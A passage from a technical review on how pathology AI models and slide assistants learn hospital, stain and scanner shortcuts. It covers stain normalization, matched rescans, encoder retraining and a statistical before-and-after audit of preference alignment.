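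### Shortcuts that work everywhere

Testing at new hospitals can't expose a shortcut that also works there. Gustav and colleagues found one in their own model. Several of the mutations it predicted well, including those in RNF43 and BRAF, often occur in tumors with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair that changes how the tissue looks. The model relied heavily on that appearance. Among patients with the same MSI status, it was much worse at predicting who had a mutation. MSI and these mutations are associated at every hospital, so the model still performed well on patients from other hospitals.

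In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues report the same problem across several cancers and types of model. They analyzed more than 8,000 patient samples, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. The models were substantially less accurate within groups such as high-grade breast cancers. For some predictions, the models were right just over 80% of the time, while predictions from tumor grade alone were right about 75% of the time. The team recommends testing models within such subgroups and against simple baselines such as tumor grade.

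These shortcuts rely on real biology, but an artifact can be just as widespread. If pathologists at every hospital marked tumors with ink, a model could find cancer by detecting ink and pass every cross-site test. Howard and colleagues had a pathologist outline the tumor on each slide, partly to keep ink out of their analysis.

Scanners can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a prostate cancer study, describes patient groups that differ in both scanner and mix of tumor grades. If the training and test data have the same link between scanner and grade, the results will be too optimistic even if the data come from different hospitals.

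### Site-disjoint splits and outside cohorts

CleanSlide applies Howard and colleagues' principle to assistants by keeping training and test sites separate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also kept the two slides of each preference pair within one set, which prevents PairSlide from learning which diagnoses are common at the test sites. But the benchmark has no matching test on new patients from the training sites, so it can't show how much accuracy PairSlide loses at new sites.

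Splitting by TCGA site code may also leave the same hospital in both the training and test sets. The codes depend on cancer type as well as hospital, so one hospital can have several, and its breast cancers could end up in the training set and its brain tumors in the test set. A shortcut for a finding common to both, such as necrosis, might then still work on the test set. Grouping the codes by hospital before splitting would prevent this.

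BCNB and CPTAC offer a fairer comparison for published assistants trained on TCGA. Zhang, Kang and colleagues report no overlap between these two collections and TCGA training data. However, they match slides by TCGA's own identifiers, so they would miss a hospital that contributed to both TCGA and CPTAC. For this reason, they describe their figures as a lower limit.

According to *PathNavigate* (2026), the BCNB questions cover tumor type, grade, molecular subtype, and estrogen, progesterone and HER2 receptors. All the slides show breast cancer, so the test can't reveal a shortcut that links a stain to a particular organ's cancer. Studies also use different parts of the test, so two BCNB scores may not be comparable. *SlideBank* (2026), for example, reports only three of the seven tasks, with 3,042 of the 7,274 questions.

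CPTAC covers more cancers, but its tissue was prepared differently from the tissue in many training slides. *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers* used 3,481 CPTAC images from 1,329 patients with seven cancers. The lung adenocarcinoma, colon and brain samples were frozen, while the others were fixed in formalin and embedded in paraffin. An assistant trained mainly on paraffin slides could do worse on the frozen ones without using any site shortcut.

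The CPTAC test has only 240 questions, which also limits its precision. PairSlide scored 57.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.8% to 63.3%. A test this size could reliably detect only fairly large changes in accuracy from alignment.

Outside cohorts are the only practical cross-site test for EAGLE. Its training videos have no site codes, so researchers can't build a matching test of new patients from familiar sites. Its accuracy on BCNB shows how well it does on outside slides, but not how many of its errors come from a site shortcut.

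## Stain normalization and repeated scans of the same tissue

Differences between patients complicate tests at new hospitals. Researchers can rule out these differences by keeping the tissue the same and changing only the image. They can recolor the image with software or scan the same glass slide on several machines.

Stain normalization recolors slides, normally to make those from different laboratories look alike before a model processes them. If it removed the whole site signature, preference alignment would have no site shortcut left to deal with. Kömen and colleagues tested two widely used methods, Reinhard and Macenko normalization, in their 2024 study of nine encoders.

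### Reinhard normalization

Reinhard and colleagues published their method in 2001 as a way to transfer colors between images. It matches the average color of an image, and the spread around that average, to those of a target:

1. The software converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one channel for lightness and two for color.
2. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each channel, both in the image and in the target.
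3. It shifts and stretches each channel with the formula new = (old − image mean) × (target spread / image spread) + target mean.
4. It converts the result back to red, green and blue.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 in the image, and 70 and 15 in the target. A pixel with a value of 50 is one standard deviation below the mean, so it becomes 70 − 15 = 55.

The method works best when both images contain similar tissue. A tile packed with tumor nuclei is bluer than a tile of connective tissue, even if both have the same stain. Software that matches tiles one at a time pushes both toward the same average color, which removes some information about the tissue along with the difference in stain.

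### Macenko normalization

Macenko and colleagues designed their method in 2009 specifically for tissue slides. It tries to separate the two stains, so that the software can adjust each one without assuming that the images contain the same tissue. It relies on optical density, which measures how much light the tissue absorbs:

optical density = −log₁₀(light that passes through / light that enters)

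Tissue that lets 10% of the light through has an optical density of 1. Twice as much stain lets only 1% through, which gives an optical density of 2. Amounts of stain therefore add up on this scale, which they do not in ordinary pixel values. The steps are as follows:

1. The software converts each pixel's red, green and blue values to optical densities and drops pixels that are almost transparent.
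2. It treats each remaining pixel as a point in three dimensions. Because every pixel is a mixture of two stains, the points lie close to a plane, and the software finds the plane that fits them best.
3. It measures the angle of each point within that plane. Pixels with mostly hematoxylin lie near one edge of the cloud and pixels with mostly eosin near the other. The software takes the directions of these two edges as the colors of the two stains.
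4. It calculates how much of each stain every pixel contains.
5. It rescales these amounts so that their high values, usually the 99th percentile, match those of the target.
6. It rebuilds the image with the target's stain colors and converts it back to ordinary pixel values.

This example uses invented numbers and omits blue light to keep the arithmetic short. One unit of hematoxylin adds (0.8, 0.6) to the optical densities for red and green, and one unit of eosin adds (0, 1). A pixel with densities of (0.8, 1.1) therefore contains 1 unit of hematoxylin and 0.5 units of eosin. In the target, hematoxylin has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and its high values are 1.5 times as large, while eosin is the same. Normalization therefore changes the pixel's densities to 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 1.7). The pixel now lets through 13% of the red light instead of 16%, and 2% of the green light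 instead of 8%.

Both methods change the color of each pixel but leave the shapes in the image unchanged. As *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* notes, such methods do not explicitly address differences in scanner optics, resolution, compression or image processing, and they may suppress color that matters for diagnosis.

### What recoloring leaves behind

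Kömen and colleagues recolored every tile in both of their datasets to match the average color statistics of 500 tiles from the lung cancer slides, then repeated their experiments. Recoloring made the site harder to identify with every encoder and every type of classifier. But for most encoders, a linear probe still identified the correct site for more than 80% of the lung cancer tiles and more than 97% of the CAMELYON16 tiles, far above chance.

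Classifiers that compare distances between features lost more accuracy than the linear probes. The team infers that recoloring removes the more dominant parts of the site signature and leaves subtler ones that a probe can still detect.

They also repeated the experiment in which the hospital predicts cancer in the training data but the test data reverse the link. Recoloring helped most where the link was strong. But when the hospital predicted cancer perfectly in training, the classifiers still did worse than guessing, so they were relying largely on the hospital to diagnose cancer.

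Recoloring slides to test a finished assistant has the same limit. Unchanged answers do not rule out a shortcut, because the assistant may be relying on a part of the signature that recoloring does not alter, or it may be ignoring the slide altogether. Changed answers are more informative, since they show that the assistant is sensitive to color.

But a model can be sensitive to color without using it as a shortcut. Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, used the Macenko method to recolor prostate tiles to match nine staining schemes. They included only tiles that their cancer detector had classified correctly in its usual colors, so every error came from the recoloring. Accuracy fell substantially with schemes that looked poor to the team. Depending on the scheme, the detector tended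 either to miss tumors or to mistake benign glands for tumors. It had been trained on images normalized to a single standard scheme, so it may have made these errors because the colors were unfamiliar.

The direction of the errors helps distinguish these explanations. In the earlier example of 200 slides, a model that follows the rule "purple means cancer" would change its answer from "cancer" to "benign" when a purple slide turns pink, and from "benign" to "cancer" when a pink slide turns purple. There is no particular reason to expect errors caused by unfamiliar colors to follow the training hospitals' cancer rates.

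The colors also have to be realistic, or the test will mostly measure how a model reacts to images that no laboratory would produce. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) takes stain colors and intensities from 77 real combinations of stain and imaging device, and uses them to simulate staining differences in tests of models that detect microsatellite instability.

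### Scanning the same slide again

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues also scanned the slides of 51 patients on three scanners. After Macenko normalization, the detector's features still grouped the tiles by scanner. Only a generative network, which redraws a tile in the style of another scanner, removed the grouping. But the network could also alter the cells in the tile, so if a model's diagnosis changed, the scanner style might not be the cause.

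Matched scans avoid the problem because they don't rely on software to imitate the artifact. The same glass slide goes through two scanners, so the patient, cells, thickness and stain are identical, and any change in a model's answer comes from the scanning. The scans capture every difference between the machines, including differences in sharpness and compression that a recoloring formula leaves out.

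Varying the stain is harder, because a laboratory can't easily stain the same section in 13 different ways. Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024), in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, used adjacent sections instead. Each slide in their dataset, PLISM, holds small samples of 46 human tissues, including several cancers. They chose 13 of 64 staining recipes. One was their laboratory's routine recipe. The other 12 were two for each of six types of hematoxylin solution, one in which the hematoxylin and eosin looked most alike and one in which they looked most distinct. They scanned the 13 slides on seven scanners, which gave 91 whole-slide images, and aligned the images so that the same 3,417 places appear in all of them. A separate part of the dataset contains photographs from six smartphones.

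In PLISM, images from different scanners show the same cells, but images of different stains come from adjacent sections, which contain different cells. The median alignment error between adjacent sections was 43 µm, several times the width of a typical nucleus. A model's answer about tissue type should still be the same across stains, but its count of dividing cells could correctly change because the cells differ.

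PLISM also covers less variety than one might expect from 91 images. All the tissue comes from the University of Tokyo Hospital, and one company, Hamamatsu, made four of the seven scanners. The 2026 protocol excludes two of the recipes because they leave the slide in hematoxylin for about 24 hours, which is impractical in a clinic. Because all the slides come from the same block of samples, PLISM can't be used to test the effect of differences in fixation. A model whose answers stay the same across all 91 images could still use a site signature that comes from how a hospital fixes its tissue.

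### Stable rankings and shifting probabilities

*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measures how changing the scanner affects predictions for the same slide. The team scanned 384 breast cancer slides, one per patient, from one Stockholm hospital on each of five scanners. Two of the scanners were the same model and served as a control. Using features from 14 frozen encoders, the team trained classifiers on TCGA slides to predict tumor grade and the status of three receptors, then ran them on all five scans of each Stockholm slide.

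The AUROC was mostly similar across scanners, so a standard evaluation would have found little wrong. But the predicted probabilities shifted systematically with the scanner.

This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks the patients. Suppose that on one scanner, a classifier assigns probabilities of high-grade tumor of 0.80 and 0.60 to two patients who have one, and 0.40 and 0.20 to two patients with low-grade tumors. On a second scanner, the same four slides get 0.65, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Both high-grade tumors rank above both low-grade tumors each time, so the AUROC is 1 on both scanners. With a cutoff of 0.5, however, the classifier finds both high-grade tumors on the first scanner but only one on the second. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), on detecting dividing cells, also concludes that the sensitivity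 of a fixed cutoff changes when the scanner does.

Pathology assistants are exposed to this problem because they usually write a single diagnosis instead of ranking patients. A shift from 0.60 to 0.45 would change "high grade" to "low grade" in the text, and the full description would change to match.

Thiringer and colleagues measured how often the predicted class stayed the same across the five scans with Fleiss' kappa:

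kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two scans get the same prediction 90% of the time and chance would produce 80% agreement, kappa is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for HER2 status with Phikon-v2 to 0.85 for estrogen receptor status with CONCHv1.5, a newer version of CONCH. Predicted probabilities agreed almost perfectly between the two scanners that were the same model, so ordinary variation between repeated scans doesn't explain the shifts.

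CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were the most consistent encoders on four of the five tasks. This is encouraging for SlideChat and PairSlide, which use CONCH, although the two encoders were not among the most accurate and no encoder was reliably robust. Virchow2 has one of the highest scores on PathoROB's robustness index, but changing the scanner altered which slides it represented as similar more than it did for most encoders. The two tests measure different properties, so an encoder can keep tumor and normal tissue apart across hospitals and still lose the finer similarities between one patient's tumor and another's.

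Consistency can also be misleading. An older network trained on everyday photographs predicted HER2 status fairly consistently but poorly. Only 8.8% of the patients were HER2-positive, so a model that nearly always predicts "negative" will rarely give inconsistent results. This test therefore needs a blank-image score for comparison, as cross-site tests do.

A model's predictions can also change locally between scans of the same slide. *UWarp* (2025) aligns these scans precisely enough to compare predictions at each location. It was tested on 50 slides scanned on five scanners, using a model that predicts response to breast cancer treatment. The predictions agreed better between some pairs of scanners than others, and those from one scanner agreed less with the rest. Comparing only whole-slide results could miss such differences if they cancel out across the slide.

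### Training the later layers on matched scans

Matched scans can be used for training as well as testing. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) froze eight encoders and trained only the small network that turns their features into a prediction. Preference alignment of a whole-slide assistant also leaves the encoder frozen, so this experiment is a useful comparison.

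The team first confirmed that the scanner can be identified from the features. Depending on the encoder, a linear probe trained on one group of bowel cancer patients was 98.6% to 100% accurate at identifying which of five scanners had produced another group's images.

They then tested survival predictions on 2,875 patients, using two tissue sections from each. A British laboratory had cut, stained and scanned one section. A Norwegian laboratory had stained the other, which was slightly thicker, and scanned it on five machines. After ordinary training, two images of the same patient got the same prediction about 80% of the time with the least consistent of the eight encoders, and 90% to 93% of the time with six of the others.

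To improve on this, the team trained the network on matched scans and added two terms to the loss. In simplified form:

loss = prediction loss + w × [feature loss + (score on scan 1 − score on scan 2)²]

The feature loss pulls together features from the same place on two scans and pushes apart features from different patients. The last term penalizes any difference between the two final scores. Agreement rose above 95% for the same six encoders, and survival predictions stayed as accurate or improved. On another task, predicting whether a tumor had spread to the lymph nodes, Virchow2's agreement rose from 83% to 97% and its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73.

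The later layers therefore learned to ignore most of the scanner signal even though the encoder was frozen. This supports the view that Zhang, Kang and colleagues were too pessimistic about what those layers can do. The figures may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because ten of the 15 possible pairs among a patient's six images differ only in scanner. The average is a weaker measure of how well the network handled the section from the other laboratory.

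Accuracy fell when the weight w was too high, although consistency kept improving. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and the task, so the team had to find it with separate data. Corrective preference pairs have the same drawback.

Penalizing the squared difference works against a model's existing reliance on the scanner, whereas the ties described earlier leave the reference model's biases in place. If a model gives the same slide a score of 0.9 on one scanner and 0.6 on another, the penalty is already 0.09 at the first training step.

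A developer could add a similar term to preference alignment by asking the assistant the same question about two scans of a slide and penalizing any difference in the answer probabilities. Training would still need the ordinary loss, because an assistant that ignored every slide would satisfy the new term perfectly. The term would also correct only for differences between the matched images, so scans of one slide on two machines can't teach an assistant to disregard a hospital's stain.

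Another way to work with a frozen encoder is to correct its features before the later layers receive them. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) uses other regions of the same slide to estimate how the scanner has shifted one region's features. The method needs matched scans for training but only a single scan afterward. It reduced the average distance between features of the same tissue on different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%, so most of the distance remained. Regions from the same slide helped more than unrelated regions from the same scanner, which fits the earlier suggestion that a network could estimate a slide's overall tint from its other tiles.

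### Retraining the encoder

Preference alignment leaves the signal in the features of a frozen encoder, whereas retraining can reduce it at the source. SPECTRA, the method that *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduced in November 2026, does this with PLISM. For a tile with one combination of stain and scanner, the encoder has to identify the same place among 900 tiles that all have another combination. The loss for one tile, leaving out a weighting step that had little effect on robustness, is

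loss = −log [ exp(s_match/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ) ]

Here s_j is the similarity between the features of the tile and those of candidate j, s_match is the similarity to the correct candidate, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The sum runs over all 900 candidates. Since the candidates all share one stain and scanner, recognizing either does not help identify the correct candidate.

The loss also penalizes features that describe the stain. If the features describe only the tissue, and the correct candidate has a similarity of 1 while each of the others has 0.5, the loss is 0.54. If half of each vector's squared length described the stain instead, the gap between the correct candidate and the others would shrink from 0.5 to 0.25, and the loss would rise to 3.27. Pair-DPO also holds the site constant but lacks this direct penalty.

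The training adjusts added parameters amounting to less than 5% of the encoder's own, and the best versions came after only 100 to 200 steps. On stains and scanners that SPECTRA had held out, the retrained encoders found the matching tile among 256 candidates at least 99% of the time across scanners and 88% to 93% of the time across stains. The tissue was the same as in training, so part of this success could come from having already seen those regions.

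*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, July 2026) reports similar gains for ten encoders, whose average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. SPECTRA raised the index of its seven encoders by between 0.048 and 0.366, in most cases to about 0.9. The table shows the five encoders that appear in both studies. Its starting values are from the SPECTRA study and differ from those in the other study by at most about 0.01.

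| Encoder | Index before | After SPECTRA | After the method of Filiot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Both sets of numbers need some caution. The SPECTRA team used PathoROB's index both to choose which version of each encoder to keep and to report that version's performance, so its gains are somewhat optimistic, as the team acknowledges. Nobody outside Filiot and colleagues' team can check their procedure. According to the SPECTRA study, their paper had no method section as of September 2026 and did not specify the loss or the training data. They released two of the retrained encoders, so others can at least test the results.

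Filiot and colleagues show most clearly what retraining changed. They automatically grouped the features of lymph node tiles from five Dutch hospitals and scored how well the groups matched the hospitals and the diagnoses, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. For Phikon-v2, the hospital score fell from 0.46 to 0.01 after retraining and the diagnosis score rose from 0.00 to 0.67, although the retraining data included no slides from these hospitals.

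In a plot of the original features, the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed one cluster, while the two with other scanners each formed their own. Much of the dominant hospital signature in these slides therefore seems to come from the scanner, which can be varied directly by scanning the same tissue on different machines. Retraining helped the older encoder Phikon less, raising its index on the same lymph node dataset only from 0.01 to 0.24.

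The retrained encoders also did better on most other tasks. With SPECTRA, the average AUROC on 38 CPTAC tasks rose for all seven encoders, by 0.009 to 0.038. This evidence is more independent than the index, because CPTAC was not used to choose the versions.

One set of TCGA tiles was an exception, with accuracy falling in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. A drop on TCGA would be expected if the old encoders had benefited from recognizing the site, but it could also mean that retraining removed useful information about the tissue. The SPECTRA team can't tell which explanation is right. Repeating the test with preserved-site cross-validation would help. If accuracy still fell, lost tissue information would be the more likely cause.

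After retraining with SPECTRA, confidence scores matched actual accuracy less well for four of the seven encoders. That measure doesn't compare scanners, so it doesn't show whether retraining fixed the shifting probabilities that Thiringer and colleagues found. In their study, H0-mini, which its developers had designed for robustness, gave more consistent predictions across scanners than the larger model it came from, but its probabilities still shifted.

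Other teams pursue the same goal without matched scans. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, used strongly altered images to train a small add-on to the encoder and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, used adversarial training to separate hospital information from other information.

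None of the robustness scores from SPECTRA or from Filiot and colleagues measures how well a classifier can predict the site from the retrained features, so those features may still reveal it.

### Repaired encoders in assistants

No published study appears to have put a repaired encoder into a pathology assistant, aligned the assistant on preferences and then tested it for a site shortcut. *PathChat-SegR1* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its model, from a different team than PathChat's, outlines the image region that a user describes in words. The team trained the encoders to try to make their features independent of the stain, then trained the language model with reinforcement learning.

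The reward in that last stage measures how well the outline overlaps with the correct one, so no judge compares two answers. A stain shortcut would probably help the model less with this reward than with one for the right diagnosis, because the overall tint of an image might reveal that it contains a tumor, but not where the tumor is. The supplement to *PathChat-SegR1* reports the accuracy of the outlines and the quality of the written reports, but no results from a site probe or matched scans.

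Neither SPECTRA nor Filiot and colleagues retrained UNI or CONCH, the encoders behind PathChat, SlideChat and PairSlide. A developer could not simply swap in a repaired encoder, because the projector and the language model were trained on the old features. They would probably have to repeat the caption training and the supervised fine-tuning before aligning the assistant again. If site and diagnosis were still linked in that training data, the assistant could learn to use whatever site signal the repair had left.

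## A before-and-after audit of an aligned model

A developer who still has the model from just before preference alignment can directly test what alignment did to a site shortcut. The developer runs the measurements from the earlier sections on several versions of that model, using the same slides and questions. This rules out differences in encoder, earlier training or benchmark as explanations for the result, which a comparison of EAGLE with Quilt-LLaVA can't do.

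### Three versions of one model

The audit compares three models:

- The starting model has had supervised fine-tuning but no alignment. In DPO it also serves as the reference model.
- The aligned model has had the preference training.
- The control begins as a copy of the starting model. It trains for as many further steps as the aligned model, on the same slides and questions, but only learns to reproduce the preferred answers.

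The control is needed because further training changes a model even without preferences. Kim and colleagues measured how many of the statements in a reference X-ray report also appeared in LLaVA-Med's report. The share fell from 15.8% to 11.0% after DPO on pairs with invented errors, and it also fell to 11.0% after supervised training alone. The drop after DPO therefore doesn't show that the preferences did harm.

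Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, used this kind of control for general vision-language models. They trained copies of one model on the same 20,000 examples, using either DPO or supervised training on the better answers. They detached the image encoders and trained linear probes on them to classify ordinary photographs. In one configuration, probe accuracy was 1.8 points higher after DPO than after supervised training.

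That training updated the whole model, including the encoder. A pathology developer who does the same needs to run a new site probe on the encoder's features after alignment, because an encoder that captures more visual detail may also capture more of the stain.

Zhang and colleagues trained a similar control for PairSlide. They also chose the weight of the preference loss by a rule fixed in advance, then retrained the chosen version with three random seeds. An audit should also repeat the training with different seeds, since two runs that differ only in the seed may rely on the site to different degrees.

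### Five measurements

The developer takes the same five measurements on each version:

- **Site probes** on the encoder's features, the projector's output and several hidden layers of the language model. If the encoder is frozen, its result should be identical for all three versions.
- **Answer changes** between matched scans of the same tissue, and between an image and its recolored copy.
- **Accuracy at unseen sites**, along with accuracy on new patients from familiar sites.
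- **The blank-image score**, along with accuracy when the model receives another patient's slide.
- **Rated answer quality**, from pathologists who don't know which version wrote each answer. They mark correctness separately, and someone counts how often the explanations mention stain or scanner.

A probe score can fall even if alignment hasn't removed the feature. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six alignment methods and found that DPO made preferred and rejected text harder to separate with a linear probe in two model families. A similar effect on site information would look like removal even if the information were still there in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read. The audit should therefore also include a more flexible probe.

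Changes in a model's answers between scanners need to be compared with a baseline. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reworded multiple-choice questions about slides without changing their meaning. Four models changed their answers on 8–23% of the questions, although their accuracy did not measurably change. The models were apparently close to undecided on many questions, so a small disturbance could change their answers, and some changes between scanners may have nothing to do with a shortcut. Scanning the same slides twice on one machine gives a suitable baseline.

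### From results to a verdict

The table compares the aligned model with the starting model. The control shows whether the preferences caused the difference or further training alone would have produced it. "Image gain" means accuracy with the slide minus the blank-image score.

| Site probe on the language model | Answer changes | Image gain | Rated quality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to near chance | Fall to the baseline | Holds or grows | Any | Signal removed after the encoder |
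| Stays high | Fall | Holds or grows | Any | Signal present but ignored, at least partly |
| Stays high | No change | Holds | Rises | Shortcut hidden behind better answers |
| Stays high | No change | Holds | No change | Alignment made no difference |
| Falls | No change | Holds | Any | Signal probably still there in a form the probe misses |
| Any | Rise | Holds or grows | Any | Reliance probably grew |
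| Any | Fall | Shrinks | Any | Model uses the slide less, so no verdict |

The last row is the easiest to misread. If a model stops using the image, its answers also stop changing when the scanner changes, so the developer may mistakenly think that alignment has removed the shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues found that SlideChat answered 74.8% of 1,227 SlideBench questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. Substituting another patient's slide made no measurable difference either. Before any pathology training, the language model inside SlideChat scored only 43.5% without slides, so about 31 points of SlideChat's accuracy came from learning patterns in the questions. An audit that used these questions could find few answer changes however much the model relied on stain. The developer should choose questions that the starting model answers clearly better with the slide.

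A model can score high on blank images and still make good use of slides, as PairSlide showed. The table therefore reports the image gain, although that gain can still come from stain.

The "ignored" verdict may mean that the site signal no longer affects the answer, or that it still pushes toward the site's usual diagnosis but stronger tissue evidence outweighs it. The answers may look the same in both cases. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) found similar opposing effects in a text-only model by disabling attention layers one at a time and measuring how much each supported the desired answer. DPO changed these effects substantially, but 11 of the 32 layers still worked against the desired answer on average. A pathology audit should therefore include ambiguous tissue, where a weak site signal is more likely to decide the answer.

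The table omits accuracy at unseen sites because the gap between familiar and new hospitals can shrink even while the model relies more on site. This measure works better as a check for side effects. If it falls along with probe accuracy and the number of answer changes, alignment may have removed useful information about the tissue as well as the stain.

### A published before-and-after comparison

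In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) tested a model for a different kind of shortcut before and after alignment. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B written patient records and asked whether each patient had major depression. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.15. Adding a statement that MRI data were available raised the score to 0.73, although the model received no such data. An irrelevant sentence about the weather lowered it to 0.06.

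They then trained the model with an extension of DPO on 17,202 preference pairs. The preferred answers were correct and based on the records alone, while the rejected ones mentioned MRI findings. The training pairs came from a different group of patients and concerned cognitive decline.

| Input | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 0.153 | 0.459 |
| Records and mention of MRI | 0.728 | 0.496 |
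| Records, mention of MRI and actual MRI data | 0.723 | 0.477 |

After alignment, no answer mentioned MRI findings, and mentioning MRI in the prompt raised the score by only 0.04. Vu and Balloccu leave open whether alignment removed the shortcut. Alignment may have suppressed the process behind the earlier gain, or it may only have taught the model not to write about MRI, which could have deprived it of a useful cue.

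A control trained only on the preferred answers would show how much of the change came from the rejected ones. Counting answer changes for individual patients would also help, because two F1 scores can be nearly equal even when many answers changed in opposite directions. The final scores are not far above the 0.40 expected from guessing, so the model may respond less to the mention of MRI partly because it makes little use of its input.

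### An example with 400 tissue regions

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer scans 400 tissue regions, each from a different patient, on two scanners and asks the model to diagnose each scan, both before and after alignment. The diagnoses differ between scanners for 48 regions (12%) before alignment and 44 (11%) after.

Both versions saw the same regions, so the developer can compare them region by region:

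| | Aligned model changes its answer | Aligned model keeps its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model changes its answer | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Starting model keeps its answer | 14 | 338 | 352 |
| Total | 44 | 356 | 400 |

The 18 regions that became stable and the 14 that became unstable determine the difference:

fall = (18 − 14) / 400 = 1.0 percentage point

standard error = √(18 + 14 − (18 − 14)²/400) / 400 = 1.4 percentage points

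The 95% confidence interval is 1.0 ± 1.96 × 1.4, or from a rise of 1.8 points to a fall of 3.8. Treating the two results as separate samples would widen the margin of error from 2.8 to 4.4 points. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* warns that this simple formula can perform poorly and cites simulations in which Tango's method was among the best. Tango's method gives almost the same interval here, from a rise of 1.9 points to a fall of 3.9.

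The result does not establish whether alignment reduced the answer changes or left them the same. The "hidden" verdict requires evidence that there was no meaningful fall, so the developer has to decide in advance how large a fall would matter. The interval just excludes a fall of 4 points, but the test is too small to rule out a fall of 2 points.

To plan a test that could detect a fall from 12% to 8%, the developer can use a formula for paired yes-or-no results, which also appears in the dental trial protocol *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*:

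n = [1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − δ²)]² / δ²

Here δ is the fall to detect, 0.04, and d is the share of regions on which one version changes its answer and the other doesn't. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The share d is usually unknown beforehand, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for it:

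| Assumption | d | Regions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only makes answers more stable | 4% | 194 |
| Same share as in the example | 8% | 391 |
| The two versions' answer changes are unrelated | 18.1% | 885 |

The 400 regions are therefore just enough if d is about 8%. A small pilot would estimate d better than a guess would.

These figures assume one region per patient. Regions from the same patient tend to give similar results, so each adds less information than a region from a new patient. With five regions per patient and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, from 391 to 704 regions. The interval in the example would also widen, with limits at a rise of 2.7 points and a fall of 4.7, so it would no longer exclude a 4-point fall.

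The baseline affects how large the fall seems. If rescanning on the same machine changes 5% of answers, the second scanner accounts for only about 7 points of the original 12%. A fall to 8% would leave 3 points, cutting the scanner's effect by more than half.

As with recolored images, the direction of the changes helps identify a shortcut. Suppose one scanner came from a hospital that supplied mostly cancers in training. If 40 of the starting model's 48 changed answers are "cancer" on that scanner and "benign" on the other, the model probably associates the scanner with cancer. If the changes split 24 to 24, switching scanners probably disturbs the model's answers without favoring either diagnosis.

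The developer repeats the calculation with the control in place of the starting model. If the control also changes its answer on about 11% of regions, there is little evidence that the preferences made a difference.

### Varying the shortcut itself

Matched scans isolate the effect of the scanner, but hospitals also differ in staining, fixation and patients. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to test for a shortcut even when the suspected feature has a real connection to disease. They studied age and race, but their design can also be applied to site.

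They trained chest X-ray classifiers with an extra output that predicted the patient's age. By rewarding or penalizing that prediction to different degrees, they produced 125 models that encoded age more or less strongly. They then checked whether the models that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age, which would mean that the age signal was contributing to the uneven errors.

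For detecting fluid around the lungs, the pattern was weak in the original data, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the team resampled the training data to make patients with the finding about 11 years older on average than the others. The pattern disappeared when the team balanced the ages.

The experiment also shows why an audit can't rely on probes alone. Models that encoded age about equally well, and so would have scored about the same on a probe, varied in performance by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

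A developer would adapt the test to site by replacing age with the hospital. If the encoder is frozen, the extra output would have to go on the projector or the language model. A simpler version would vary only the preference pairs, so that the site-typical answer wins in 80%, 50% or 20% of them. If answers change more often when that share is higher, the pairs are affecting the shortcut.

Training PairSlide took 44.5 hours on two high-end GPUs, so few developers would train 125 versions. Training only a handful would give a less precise result. Brown and colleagues also note that their test detects a shortcut but doesn't measure its strength, and that it is unreliable unless the intervention changes the encoding over a wide range.

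### Keeping new hospitals truly new

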